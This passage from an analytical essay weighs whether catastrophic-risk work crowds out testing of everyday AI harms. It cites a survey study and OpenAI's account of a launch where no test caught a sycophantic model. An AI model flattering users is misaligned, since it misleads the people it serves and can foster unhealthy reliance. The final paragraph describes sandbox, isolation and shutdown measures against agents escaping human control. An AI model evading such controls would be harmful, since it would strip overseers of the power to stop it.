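Some critics, including *Nature* in a June 2023 editorial, argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that people already suffer. The claim could be about public concern, politicians' time or company spending, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

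In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim that such warnings are a distraction. But Hoes and Gilardi did not measure safety budgets, where the trade-off is more direct because testers can't spend the same hour on both kinds of harm.

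The sycophancy failure gives the critics more concrete evidence. OpenAI says its review of general model behaviour was less robust and formal than its review of the risks it tracked. The tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, such as building a weapon, and there was no equivalent test for sycophancy.

That establishes unequal treatment, but to show that work on catastrophic risks displaced work on sycophancy, critics would need evidence that it took away staff or time. OpenAI's account suggests another cause. The company already had researchers studying emotional reliance, but it hadn't made their work part of the release process. In the final decision, it gave more weight to favourable user ratings than to testers' doubts. Nothing in its account indicates that weapons tests influenced that decision, and cancelling them wouldn't have changed the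 ratings.

Company records could help to show whether work on catastrophic risks displaces testing of everyday behaviour, if outsiders could see them. They would need to look at staff numbers as well as shares of the budget. Suppose a company has ten people testing everyday behaviour and ten testing for catastrophic risks, then hires 20 more for the second group. The everyday team's share of the staff falls from a half to a quarter, although nobody has left it. It would be displacement if the company instead moved five of the everyday team's ten people to the second group.

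Some safety work addresses both known hazards and speculative risks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restricted its test systems' internet access, strengthened the barriers between them and began building a faster way to shut down a test. These measures guard against agents that escape human control, and a security engineer would also recommend most of them for ordinary company systems such as payroll.
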